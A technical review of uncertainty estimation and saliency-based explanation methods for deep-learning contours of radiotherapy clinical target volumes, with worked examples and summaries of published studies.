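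Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration in a minority of patients. Suppose a network is 95% confident in its labels for a set of voxels. Ordinary patients contribute 95% of the voxels, and the network labels 97% of these correctly, but it labels only 57% correctly in the unusual patients who contribute the rest. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%, so calibration looks perfect. Brioso and colleagues cite studies of medical images in which calibration looked acceptable across a dataset but was worse for individual patients.

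### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out patients to find a margin that covers the reference contour with a guaranteed minimum probability. Suppose a hospital has 99 patients whose scans were not used to train the network. For each one, it measures how far it would have to expand the network's contour to cover the whole reference contour, then sorts the 99 distances. For 90% coverage it takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, which might be 7 mm. If a new patient comes from the same population, expanding the contour by 7 mm will cover the reference contour with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the network's p values are badly calibrated.

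*Beyond morphological dilation* (Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga, 2026) reports that conformal methods for contours commonly rely on this kind of expansion. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) instead adjusts the threshold on p to keep the missed share of a lesion below a chosen limit. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) mentions that conformal methods can also predict a range for a contour's Dice score.

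There seem to be no published tests of conformal prediction on a CTV. The closest radiotherapy example, *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* (Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues, 2026), applied it to the heart and lungs on CT scans of breast cancer patients. The network drew a heart where the clinicians had drawn none in 3,409 of the 11,860 slices that contained both lungs. As the required coverage increased, uncertainty grew faster for these false hearts than for real ones. In one analysis, a cut-off based on that difference would have removed 136 of 237 false hearts, but also 94 of 944 real ones.

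Borden and colleagues calibrated on individual pixels, so their guarantee applies to an average pixel. A doctor wants a guarantee for the whole target in one patient, which is much stricter. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) shows that, for predicted radiation doses, the strictest guarantee for each patient produced very wide ranges.

Missing regions would cause a similar problem in a CTV. If the network omitted a nodal level in more than 10% of the held-out patients, a 90% guarantee would require giving every patient a margin wide enough to reach the missing nodes, perhaps several centimetres in every direction. If it omitted the level in only 5%, the margin could stay small, and those patients would be among the 10% whom the guarantee doesn't cover.

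### Unfamiliar patients

The guarantee no longer holds if the new patient comes from a different population, and calibration may fail too. Barragan-Montero and colleagues cite a study in which networks for diagnosing chest diseases did consistently worse on patients of one sex when trained only on the other. A useful uncertainty measure should at least rise for such patients.

Ahmed and colleagues report encouraging results in chest radiotherapy for contours of the GTV, the CTV, and seven organs and body structures. Their network calculates a confidence value for each voxel together with the contour, so it needs only one run. In 112 patients from a hospital that had contributed no training data, accuracy fell by less than 5% and confidence remained well calibrated without adjustment. But this hospital was in the same country as the others, and the team had excluded scans with severe artefacts.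 The network also estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, which is not designed to detect patients unlike those in the training data.

The researchers used the uncertainty values to predict which contours from the original hospitals would have an intersection over union below 0.85. When they pooled all nine structures, a poor contour received a higher risk score than a good one 96% of the time. Results for single structures were lower. Pooling helps because some structures, such as the oesophagus, are harder to draw than the lungs in almost every patient, so a score can do well partly by distinguishing the structures. That does not help a reviewer who needs to know which patient's CTV is wrong.

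Removing the 5% of voxels with the lowest confidence raised the average Dice score on the remaining voxels from 0.955 to 0.981. This gain also needs to be compared with the gain from removing a uniform rim around every contour. Most errors lie near the edge of a contour, so removing the rim would eliminate many of them without measuring uncertainty.

A hospital can run a more direct test by choosing patients outside the software's intended scope, such as those with metal implants or reconstructed throats, and counting the large errors in regions that the uncertainty map marks as certain.

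### Real errors or expert disagreement

*A deep learning-based framework for segmenting invisible clinical target volumes* (Balagopal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure uncertainty for an invisible target, the CTV after surgery to remove the prostate, and it shows why this is difficult. The study used CT scans from 340 patients at one Texas hospital, 50 of them for testing. The software first drew the nearby organs, then passed the bladder and rectum contours to the network that drew the CTV, because guidelines define this target by the organs around it. The software's CTVs had an average Dice score of 0.87 against those used in treatment. In a blinded comparison of 30 patients, physicians gave both the software's CTVs and those used in treatment an average rating of 3.3 out of 4.

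The team ran each scan through the model 50 times with a form of dropout that switches off whole blocks of neighbouring values. It then drew the average contour with an upper and lower bound meant to contain 95% of the variation. The average contour matched the clinical one well where the bounds were close together, but only sometimes where they were far apart.

The bounds were wide mainly in three places, and the researchers linked each to a difference in medical practice. At the lower end of the target, the hospital's guideline allowed some choice. Beside the bladder, physicians differed in how they weighed possible side effects. At the upper end, only some physicians included the remnants of the seminal vesicles.

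Balagopal and colleagues also tried to turn the spread into a quality score for the whole contour. Their score was the mean Dice score between each of the 50 versions and the average version. For organs, it accounted for 89% of the variation in actual Dice scores, although some of that may reflect differences between easy and difficult organs. For the CTV they found no good correlation, probably because physicians differ so much in how they draw it.

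The bounds may still be correct despite that failure. If half of physicians include the vesicle remnants, a network should show wide bounds there. Because it has no information about which physician drew the reference contour, its Dice score will vary from patient to patient while its uncertainty stays the same. The bounds show the reviewer where a decision is needed, but they are a poor guide to which patients have faulty contours.

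In an abstract for the 2026 ESTRO congress, researchers in London argue that existing methods often fail to reproduce the differences between clinicians, so they trained a network directly on those differences. For 55 patients with cervical cancer, clinicians drew an inner contour containing tissue they were confident about, a standard contour, and an outer contour at the furthest plausible edge. The network learned to produce 16 plausible versions of the nodal target. In six patients, its Dice scores against a consensus of several experts were 0.85 to 0.88. Those are good scores for the contour, but overlap with a consensus is weak evidence that the range of versions is right.

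Testing whether uncertainty marks real errors requires several expert contours for each patient, all drawn to the same protocol. High uncertainty is appropriate where the experts differ. If they agree and the network differs from them, it has made an error by their standard, and the test should count how many such errors the uncertainty map marks. Brioso and colleagues compared the network with a single reference contour, so their results cannot distinguish the network's errors from disagreement between experts.

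### What oncologists do with an uncertainty map

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, tested how an uncertainty map changes doctors' behaviour. They studied prostate cancer patients at a Swedish hospital and defined the CTV as the prostate without the seminal vesicles. This target is largely visible on the MRI scans they used, so it is much easier to check than the prostate bed after surgery.

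The team trained ten nnU-Net models for the prostate and ten for the rectum, an organ at risk, on 434 patients. At each voxel, it took the standard deviation of the ten values of p and displayed it over the MRI scan in colours from blue to red. Rogowski and colleagues describe this as a mixture of both types of uncertainty. But it mainly shows disagreement between the models, because the standard deviation would be zero if all ten gave 0.6.

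Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of contouring experience corrected the automatic contours of 35 further patients without the map. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original contours with the map. The times are for the prostate and rectum combined. The comments come from the written answers that Rogowski and colleagues published with their preprint.

| Oncologist | Median time without the map | Time saved with the map | Typical amount of CTV editing with the map | Opinion of the map |
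|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (estimated) | None (estimated) | Less | Useful on some occasions |
| C | 4.5 min | 0.7 min (15%) | No clear change | Very modestly useful |
| D | 7.0 min | 1.0 min (14%) | Less | Not useful |
| E | 6.0 min | 2.0 min (33%) | Much less | Very useful |

For the CTV, the map mainly affected editing in the areas it showed as certain, where the standard deviation was below 0.1. The oncologists changed 50% fewer voxels there than before. The researchers had expected the map to draw attention to the uncertain areas. For the rectum there was no clear trend. In the patient whose CTV changed most between the two rounds, oncologist B's contour had a Dice score against the automatic contour of 0.91 in the first round and 0.98 with the map.

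As a group, the oncologists were slightly less confident in their final CTVs when they had the map, though oncologist E was more confident. Oncologist D, who saw no benefit in the map, had the largest drop in confidence but still edited less.

Fewer edits are an improvement only if the omitted edits were unnecessary. The study had no independent reference contour, so it cannot show whether the final CTVs became more or less accurate. The automatic contours were good, with median Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99 against the oncologists' corrected versions, so many of the omitted edits may have been trivial. But the figures would be the same if doctors left errors uncorrected because the map showed those areas in blue, indicating that the model was confident. Guberina and colleagues had found that physicians correct too little when they start from a poor contour, and a map that marks the poor part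 as certain could make them correct even less.

Oncologist B warned that the coloured area felt like the "allowed" area for editing, and that changing anything outside it required being very sure. Oncologist B expected inexperienced doctors to edit outside it rarely or never. Oncologist D objected that the map left out the information doctors use to draw the target, including the tumour's stage, the pathology report and where biopsies had found cancer.

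The time savings are also uncertain. Every oncologist used the map in the second round, so some of the gain could come from having contoured the same patients before. Oncologist C was 15% faster but did not clearly edit the CTV less, which could reflect practice or quicker scrolling through areas without colour. A fairer trial would randomise the order and include some contours with known errors in areas of low uncertainty.

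### A contour check for adaptive treatment

Yan and colleagues used dropout differently in ConQuE, their program for checking contours in adaptive prostate radiotherapy. ConQuE assesses whether an existing contour is acceptable, and dropout measures the uncertainty of that assessment.

ConQuE takes one MRI slice, the contour on that slice and a code for the structure, and estimates the probability that the contour needs revision. To measure uncertainty, it runs the final layers of its network 30 times with a tenth of their values switched off, averages the results and calculates the entropy. This takes about 13 milliseconds per slice. The study used scans from 311 patients, including 31 for testing. Its good examples were approved contours of the prostate and six healthy structures, and the team made faulty ones by enlarging, shrinking, shifting or roughening them by up to about 6 mm.

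ConQuE judged 93.9% of the test slices correctly overall. For the prostate, the only treatment target, it flagged 97.3% of the faulty slices, and 85.7% of its flags were correct. Because half of the test slices were faulty, these figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the sound ones. If one slice in 20 were faulty in practice, only about one flag in four would be correct. The prostate spans roughly ten slices, so most patients with a sound contour could have at least one false alarm.

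The uncertainty value helps decide which judgements to accept automatically. The researchers used 31 other patients to find, for each structure, the highest entropy limit at which ConQuE still caught 98% of faulty slices. For the prostate this was 0.92, which excludes only judgements with an average probability between about 0.34 and 0.66. In the test patients, 96.8% of slices fell below the limit, and ConQuE caught 98.6% of the faulty ones among them. For the urethra the limit was 1, the highest possible entropy, so it excluded no judgements.

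Yan and colleagues propose a stricter limit of 0.11 for the prostate, because missing an error in the target is more serious. This limit requires about 98.5% confidence in either verdict. With it, ConQuE missed no faulty prostate slices in the test, but 33.9% of slices were too uncertain for an automatic judgement. The other 66.1% included slices that ConQuE confidently classified as faulty, which somebody would still have to correct.

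Uncertainty therefore identified the less reliable judgements in this test, but the errors were artificial and the target was visible. ConQuE also receives only one slice at a time and no patient record. It might detect a prostate contour that is 6 mm too large, but it lacks the information to detect a CTV drawn for the wrong stage of disease, and its entropy could be low for every slice of such a contour.

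## Saliency maps: which image evidence the contour rests on

An uncertainty map doesn't show which image evidence led to a contour. If a network excludes level IV from the tonsil patient's target with low uncertainty, the map would look the same whether the network used the PET scan or had learned during training to ignore it. Barragan-Montero and colleagues suggested identifying the evidence with saliency maps, which are images that show which parts of the input most influenced the model's output.

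Software can make a saliency map by calculating how the network's output responds to small changes in the scan, or by removing parts of the scan and running the network again. Neither approach can reveal evidence the network never received, such as a pathology report.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency starts from a single number, F, taken from the network's output. Let F be z, the raw output, at one voxel. The saliency of input voxel i is

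S_i = ∂F/∂x_i

where x_i is the brightness of that voxel. If raising x_i by 0.01 raises F by 0.03, S_i is about 3, so brightening the voxel pushes the output towards inclusion. A negative S_i means that brightening it pushes the output towards exclusion. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use to adjust the weights in training, gives S_i for every input voxel. If CT and PET enter as separate channels, each scan gets its own map.

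Explaining z is better than explaining p, because a gradient map of p would be almost blank where the network is most confident. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Gradients can also miss evidence that the network depends on, because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose F rises by 2 for each unit of tracer uptake in a node, up to 5 units, and then stops rising. At an uptake of 8, the gradient is zero, although the node has added 10 to F. The integrated gradients method avoids this by averaging the gradient along the way from a blank scan to the real one, then multiplying by the total change in uptake. Here the average is 10/8 = 1.25 and the total change is 8, which gives the correct 10.

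Grad-CAM looks at a layer inside the network instead of the input. Each filter in the layer produces a feature map, A_k, which is high wherever the filter found its pattern. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, give the calculation, which first finds how strongly each feature map affects F and then adds up the maps with those weights:

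w_k = average of ∂F/∂A_k over all positions

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k)

With two feature maps and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position where the maps have values of 2 and 1 scores 0.8. A position with values of 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which the formula sets to zero. Grad-CAM therefore omits evidence against including tissue, which a reviewer would want to see when the software has left out a nodal level. Computing the map for −F instead of F shows this evidence.

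Grad-CAM is popular partly because it is fast and gives smooth, readable maps. But if the encoder has halved the scan's resolution four times by the chosen layer, each map value covers a block 16 voxels wide. With 1 mm voxels, that is 16 mm, more than twice the width of the tonsil patient's 7 mm node. Dagnaw and colleagues also warn that the maps can be ambiguous when one network performs several tasks with shared feature maps. This may apply to the many contouring networks that draw dozens of structures at once.

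A more serious problem for a CTV drawn from several scans is that Grad-CAM cannot show which scan the network relied on. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* that Grad-CAM produces a single map for all the scans because the network mixes them in its first layer. The map may highlight the right node without showing whether the network responded to its shape on CT or its brightness on PET.

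### Choosing the number to explain

A diagnostic network usually has one output for each diagnosis, which is the obvious choice for F, but a contouring network has one for every voxel. A 500 cm³ CTV contains half a million voxels of 1 mm³, each with its own saliency map, so someone must choose which output or combination of outputs to explain.

The simplest choice is a single voxel, but its map may reveal little. In *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025) made gradient maps for U-Nets that draw blood vessels in the liver on CT and in the brain on MRI. They chose correctly labelled voxels at branches, ends and midpoints of vessels. In 99.7% of the liver maps and 94.6% of the brain maps, the strongest influence formed a compact blob near the chosen voxel. Average influence was 109 times higher inside the blob than outside for the liver and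 356 times higher for the brain. This influence had little to do with the vessel's thickness or how many other vessels joined it.

Local evidence may be enough to recognise a visible vessel, but the outer edge of a CTV is invisible, so a saliency map that highlights only the area around a voxel there would not help a reviewer judge the contour.

A more useful choice is the summed output over the disputed part of the contour, D:

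F = Σ z_v, over all voxels v in D

For the tonsil patient, D could be the nodes behind the throat, which most oncologists included against the Danish guideline. Summing over the whole CTV instead would mostly explain levels II and III, which nobody disputes. D can also be a region that the software left out. If D is level IV on the right, most of its z values are negative, and positive saliency shows which evidence favoured including it. Positive saliency at the bright node on PET would mean that the network responded to the node, but not strongly enough to include the level.

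The sum can change without moving the contour. If z falls from 6 to 2 throughout D, the sum falls by two thirds, but p falls only from 0.998 to 0.88 and every voxel stays inside. Software can instead use the Dice score between the new contour and the original one, which changes only when voxels cross the threshold. Dice works for methods that remove evidence and redraw the contour, but not for gradients, because a tiny change to the scan usually moves no voxel across the threshold.

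### Removing evidence: occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion is the most direct test of what a contour depends on. The software covers part of a scan, runs the network again and records how much F falls. It can slide a small window across the scan, cover one organ at a time or blank out a whole scan. Occlusion takes much longer than computing a gradient. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, an occlusion map took more than 16 minutes and a gradient map about two seconds.

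Researchers can also use occlusion to check another method's map. *AI-Based Detection of Temporal Changes in MR-Linac Images* (2026) describes a network that puts a patient's prostate scans in time order. The researchers made Grad-CAM maps, then masked individual organs to see which ones the network needed. They masked both the organ's exact shape and a box around it. The box is a sensible precaution because an organ-shaped mask still reveals the organ's outline.

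Occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time, can give the wrong answer when two scans contain the same information. If an enlarged node is obvious on both CT and PET, the network may draw the same contour when either scan is covered, and occlusion would then suggest that neither scan matters.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing every combination of scans. A scan's value is the average change it makes when added, over all the orders in which the scans could be added. With M scans and a score v for each combination, the value of scan m is

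φ_m = Σ_c [|c|! (M − |c| − 1)! / M!] × [v(c and m) − v(c)]

where c runs over every combination that excludes m, including no scans at all, and |c| is the number of scans in it. The values always add up to the difference between the score with all the scans and the score with none. Four scans need only 16 runs of the network, but 20 regions would need more than a million, so for larger problems software tests a sample of the combinations.

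### A contour that ignores PET

Suppose an ensemble of networks has drawn a CTV from CT and PET, and a hospital wants to know how much each scan contributed. To save time, it tests only one of the networks. It runs that network with both scans intact, with each one blanked out in turn, and with both blanked out, then measures how closely each result agrees with the ensemble's contour. Agreement is 0 with neither scan, 0.60 with CT alone, 0.50 with PET alone and 0.90 with both. Even with both scans, agreement is below 1 because the single network doesn't exactly reproduce the ensemble's contour.

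CT raises the score by 0.60 when added first and by 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 when added after PET. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.50. PET raises the score by 0.50 when added first and by 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 when added after CT, so its Shapley value is 0.40. The two values sum to 0.90, the score with both scans.

A second network reaches the same score but barely uses PET.

| | Network that uses both scans | Network that ignores PET |
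|---|---|---|
| Agreement with neither scan | 0 | 0 |
| CT alone | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| PET alone | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Both scans | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of CT | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Shapley value of PET | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The two contours could look identical on screen, but a PET value of 0.02 means that the second network would have drawn almost the same contour without the PET scan. That contour may still be correct, but a reviewer cannot assume that it reflects anything on PET and has to compare it with the PET scan directly.

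The result depends heavily on the region tested. Suppose PET's only effect is to add a 15 cm³ nodal level to a 500 cm³ CTV, and the network draws nothing from PET alone. The Dice score for the whole contour is still 0.985 without PET, so PET's Shapley value is less than 0.01. Within the nodal level, the Dice score is 1 with both scans and 0 with either one alone, so each scan has a Shapley value of 0.5. A low value for the whole contour therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored PET where it mattered.

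A high value doesn't prove that the network used PET correctly either, because the network might have responded to inflamed tissue. If the registration had left the tonsil patient's PET image 8 mm too high, the network could have relied on the bright node and still misplaced the edge of the target.

It is also hard to say what PET's value should be. A network that draws visible tumour is likely to use PET heavily, but routine nodal levels follow anatomy visible on CT. During commissioning, a hospital could calculate PET's value within a nodal level for past patients with and without a PET-positive node there. If the value is near zero in both groups, the network probably doesn't use PET to choose levels.

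### KernelSHAP on a nodal CTV

The most relevant experiment on a real CTV is in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026), from the Milan group that also tested uncertainty methods on lymph node and spleen targets. The group trained an nnU-Net to draw the nodal and spleen CTVs on CT scans of 32 patients with blood cancers, then explained its contours in another eight.

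KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible combinations of regions. In each run, it masks a different random selection of regions and records the score. It then fits a weighted linear formula that predicts the score from which regions were left visible. Each region's coefficient is its estimated Shapley value.

The user first marks the part of the contour to explain. The software then crops the scan to the surrounding area that could influence the network's output there, and divides the crop into regions. Brioso and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

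- whole organs, typically about nine regions
- regular blocks that ignore anatomy, typically several hundred
- the same blocks, cut along organ boundaries so that no block mixes two organs

To remove a region, they set its voxels to −1024, the CT value for air. They scored the result in four ways: the sum of z over the voxels that remained in the target, the Dice score against the original contour, soft Dice (a version that uses z), and "false positives", the voxels that joined the target after masking.

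All four scores compare the network's contour on the masked scan with its own contour on the unmasked scan, not with an expert's. A "false positive" here is therefore tissue that the network added when part of the scan was missing, rather than tissue that it wrongly includes on the intact scan. Likewise, the first three scores identify the image evidence that the original contour depends on, whether or not that contour is correct.

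The researchers then tested faithfulness, or how well the explanation matches what the model computes. They removed regions from most to least important according to the explanation, then in the reverse order. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the average gap between the two curves, after rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1. A random ranking would give a gap of about zero.

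| Score explained | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Blocks cut along organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the original contour | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Dice with the original contour | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Soft Dice | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| "False positives" | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks did best on the first three scores, but Brioso and colleagues warn against concluding that they explain the contour better. Some blocks contained the target itself. Replacing the lymph nodes with air destroys their contour, which produces a large gap, but a reviewer learns nothing new from it. Regions that follow organ boundaries are easier to interpret because the reviewer can name the structure the contour depended on.

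For false positives, regular blocks had the largest gap before rescaling, but blocks cut along organ boundaries did best after it. Different parts of one organ sometimes had opposite effects. The maps also suggest that the same anatomy can both support the original contour and lead the network to add tissue elsewhere.

Computing one explanation took about one hour with whole organs, two hours with the cut blocks and two and a half hours with regular blocks. It took this long even though the software reused earlier results for parts of the scan that a given mask didn't touch, which covered 15% to 32% of the calculation. These times could suit an investigation of a puzzling contour, but are too long for routine review, let alone for treatment that staff adapt at each session.

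The results are preliminary because there were only eight test patients, and no clinician used the explanations. The faithfulness test fills removed regions with the same air value used to produce the explanation, so it cannot show whether removing tissue another way would change the result.

The network received only CT, so the study did not examine how much each scan contributes to a CTV contour when a network receives more than one. The method could measure this if the software treated each organ on each scan as a separate region, which would turn nine regions into 18 for CT and PET.

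### What MRI and PET contribute

Three kinds of experiment measure how much a scan contributes, and their results can differ. Researchers can train separate networks with and without the scan, which shows how useful its information is. They can remove the scan from a network trained with it, which shows how much that network depends on it. Or they can add up a saliency map over each scan and compare the totals.

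Networks trained separately on PET and CT usually outline visible tumours much better from PET. In *Multimodal Spatial Attention Module for Targeting Multimodal PET-CT Lung Tumor Segmentation* (2020), a U-Net for lung tumours scored 18.3 out of 100 for overlap with CT alone, 72.0 with PET alone and 71.8 with both. For soft-tissue sarcomas, the scores were 47.9, 63.5 and 64.5. *ISA-Net* (2022) also reports much better results with PET alone than with CT alone in two sets of scans, and the best results in each set came from using both. A low Shapley value for a scan is not always a defect, because in the lung example a network that did not use CT would have lost no overlap.

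In *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy*, Chopra and Kurt (2026) compared Shapley values with retraining for visible brain tumours. They trained 11 networks on different selections from four types of MRI scan and tested them in 28 patients. The network trained on all four types had an average Dice score of 0.687. The network trained on only contrast-enhanced T1 (which highlights active tumour) and T2-FLAIR (which highlights swelling) scored 0.676.

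Shapley values for the four-scan network were also highest for those two scan types, at 0.336 for T2-FLAIR and 0.258 for contrast-enhanced T1. The best network trained on a single type, however, used contrast-enhanced T1. These results are compatible because a network trained on several types may rely most on one even if another would be more useful on its own.

The closest evidence for radiotherapy targets comes from *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (Pan, Luca and colleagues, 2026). The system redraws targets and organs on the day of treatment from a cone-beam CT, the lower-quality scan that the treatment machine takes. It can also use earlier MRI and PET-CT scans after aligning them with the new one. The researchers compared contours drawn with and without the extra scans in patients who had them.

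Leaving out MRI lowered the Dice score by 0.01 to 0.09, depending on the structure, and leaving out PET-CT lowered it by 0.01 to 0.11. The loss from leaving out PET-CT was larger for some target-related structures. Using both scans improved the widest range of organs and targets, but only 14.1% of the evaluated patients had both.

Pan and colleagues don't separate CTVs from other targets in these ranges, so the effect on a CTV could fall inside or outside them. The network also receives the target contour from the original plan, which clinicians may have drawn using the same MRI or PET scan. Some of the scan's information would then still reach the network after the researchers removed it, so the experiment probably understates how much the target depends on the scan.

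Jin and colleagues tested whether saliency maps identify the right scan. Their network graded brain tumours from four types of MRI and did no contouring. They ranked the scans by Shapley value, then checked whether each of 16 saliency methods gave the same order. Agreement (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.87 for multiplying the gradient by the brightness of the scan, but only 0.47 for the plain gradient and 0.27 for masking small patches. It also varied widely between tests of the same method. Three methods, including Grad-CAM, gave the same map for every scan, so they could not rank them.

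If a hospital only wants to know whether the network uses PET, calculating the Shapley values directly is simpler. With two input scans, this takes four runs of the network and gives a number instead of a coloured image that a reviewer has to interpret.

### Do the maps describe the network?

A saliency map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network's calculation. One test is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones. This removes everything the network learned about the task, so its saliency map should change completely. If the map barely changes, it probably shows features of the image, such as edges, that would stand out whatever the network had learned.

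Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran this test on eight methods, using networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia on chest X-rays. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output. A method passed if its final maps differed from the originals at least as much as maps of two unrelated patients usually differ. Five methods failed for collapsed lung and two for pneumonia, while Grad-CAM passed for both conditions. XRAI located the disease best but failed for both, so a map can highlight the right place without depending much on what the network learned.

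Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different starting weights and compared the saliency maps. For collapsed lung, six of the eight methods scored below 0.5 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two U-Nets trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98. The low similarity is weaker evidence against the maps, because two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence, and faithful maps would then differ.

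It is reasonable to use only saliency methods that pass the randomisation test, but a hospital should repeat the test on its own contouring network because the results differed between two chest X-ray tasks. Occlusion and Shapley values have an advantage here because they are calculated directly from changes in the network's output.

These methods are limited because they feed the network images unlike those it was trained on. A CT scan with a block of air in the middle of the neck is physically impossible, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real patients. *LCE* (2024), a study of ultrasound diagnosis, reports a network that classified a completely black image as benign with 96% probability. Blacking out part of a scan therefore removed evidence and also pushed the network towards a benign result, which made the Shapley values misleading.

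PET has the same problem. As an input to the network, a blank PET scan resembles a scan with no tracer uptake anywhere, which suggests that there is no active tumour rather than that information is missing.

Chopra and Kurt used each scan's average value within the brain as the replacement, while Jin and colleagues filled covered patches with random values that had the same average and spread as the scan. Brioso and colleagues plan to fill the gaps with realistic tissue. Developers can also leave out scans at random during training, so that the network is trained on cases with missing scans. None of these is clearly right, so it makes sense to calculate the values with two or three replacements. If PET's value is near zero with all of them, it is much safer to conclude that the network does not use PET.

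Grad-CAM doesn't require masked images, but its map depends on which network layer is chosen. Brioso and colleagues cite earlier work in which maps from the narrowest part of a contouring network differed greatly from maps near its output. *Modality-Projection Universal Model for Comprehensive Full-Body Medical Imaging Segmentation* (2024), which covers healthy organs on CT, MRI and PET, shows the same dependence. The map from the model's shallowest layer highlighted edges, and on PET the maps from shallow layers were concentrated on spots of high uptake.

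Someone who compares maps from different layers and picks the one that makes the most medical sense is selecting for plausibility. Developers should choose the layer before looking at the patient's map, or show maps from several layers.

A stricter test uses images for which the researchers know what the network relies on. Jin and colleagues created artificial brain tumours whose shape on contrast-enhanced T1 always matched their grade, while their shape on FLAIR matched it 70% of the time. Further tests showed that the network used only the contrast-enhanced T1 scan. A perfect map would have placed all its weight on the tumour in that scan. The best of the 16 methods tested placed 49% there on average, and Grad-CAM placed 2%. Grad-CAM scored low partly because it copies one coarse map onto all four scans, but methods that produce a separate map for each scan also did poorly.

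A method's ranking can also depend on the measure of quality. Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, ranked 13 methods on 24 measures, using a network that predicts whether head and neck cancer will return. Integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, were among the top three for faithfulness, simplicity and agreement with the tumour's location, but near the bottom for stability under slight changes to the image.

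The high score for location may be partly due to the study's design. Ma and colleagues averaged the CT scan, the PET scan and an outline of the tumour into a single image, so the tumour was already bright in the input. Both methods compare the image with a baseline, which tends to highlight bright areas. Averaging also made it impossible to separate PET's contribution from CT's.

### Right and wrong contours

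Even a faithful map might not help a reviewer decide whether to approve a contour. Jin and colleagues compared maps for correctly and incorrectly graded brain tumours, scoring each by how much of its weight lay on the tumour in the scans that mattered. The average difference was statistically significant for 12 of the 16 methods, but the two groups overlapped so much that one patient's score gave little indication of whether the network was right.

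Errors in contours may be no easier to find with saliency maps. If the software leaves out level IV for the tonsil patient, a map of the whole CTV would show that the network relied on the muscles, vessels and cartilage that mark the edges of levels II and III, as it would for a correct contour. A map of level IV alone would be more informative, but the reviewer would have to suspect the omission before asking for it. Garret and colleagues studied only correctly labelled voxels. They suggest that wrongly labelled ones might produce a different pattern, but their results don't show whether they do.

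Supporters can fairly reply that saliency methods were meant to explain outputs, not detect errors, and are best used to test the software before a hospital adopts it. If the maps showed that PET had almost no influence on the contour in any of 20 local patients, the hospital would know to compare every contour with the PET scan by hand or choose another product. That would be useful even if individual maps could not distinguish good contours from bad ones.

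The few studies of how doctors use such maps give little reason to expect more of them at the approval stage. Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, how closely each map matched their own judgement. Agreement between the doctors' ratings was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors tended to assume that a map accurately showed the network's reasoning, and they accepted or rejected the network's result according to whether the map looked sensible. A plausible map could therefore make automation bias worse.

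Saliency maps have had mixed results in diagnosis. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a system for finding spinal fractures on X-rays that showed doctors activation maps similar to Grad-CAM. The system improved their accuracy and confidence, particularly among experienced users, but less experienced users found it more demanding. Arun and colleagues cite another study in which saliency maps did not improve clinicians' interpretation any more than the network's prediction alone did. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) describes an experiment from research on concept vectors, which represent ideas that people can name. In that experiment, saliency maps helped participants only marginally and sometimes misled them.

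None of these studies asked reviewers to find errors in a CTV, so they provide no direct evidence that saliency maps help with that task. A suitable trial would plant errors, such as a missing nodal level, in some contours and randomly assign reviewers to work with a real map, a map from a randomised network, or no map. If reviewers found as many errors with the randomised network's maps as with the real ones, any benefit over having no map would have come from looking at the scan for longer, not from the explanation.

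## Concept-based explanations: testing for clinical reasons

A saliency map may highlight a bright spot in level IV, but it doesn't show what the spot is. Oncologists justify a target in terms such as "PET-positive node" or "close surgical margin". Barragan-Montero and colleagues suggested that text explanations built on such concepts could serve as quality assurance for target contours. The tonsil patient's contour might then come with an explanation such as "right level IV included because of a PET-positive node".

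Nobody seems to have published a test of this suggestion on a CTV. The evidence comes from studies of photographs, diagnosis and a few networks that outline hearts, brain tumours and liver tumours.

### Finding a direction for a concept

The proposal relies on concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced for image classifiers. Each vector is a direction in a network's internal activations that corresponds to a concept people can name. To find one for stripes, an analyst collects striped pictures and random pictures, runs them through a trained network and records the activations at one layer. Each picture's activations form a list of numbers, which the analyst treats as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

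A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, has length 1 and points at right angles to that boundary, towards the striped side. The analyst can find it without retraining the network, even if the network's developers never labelled stripes.

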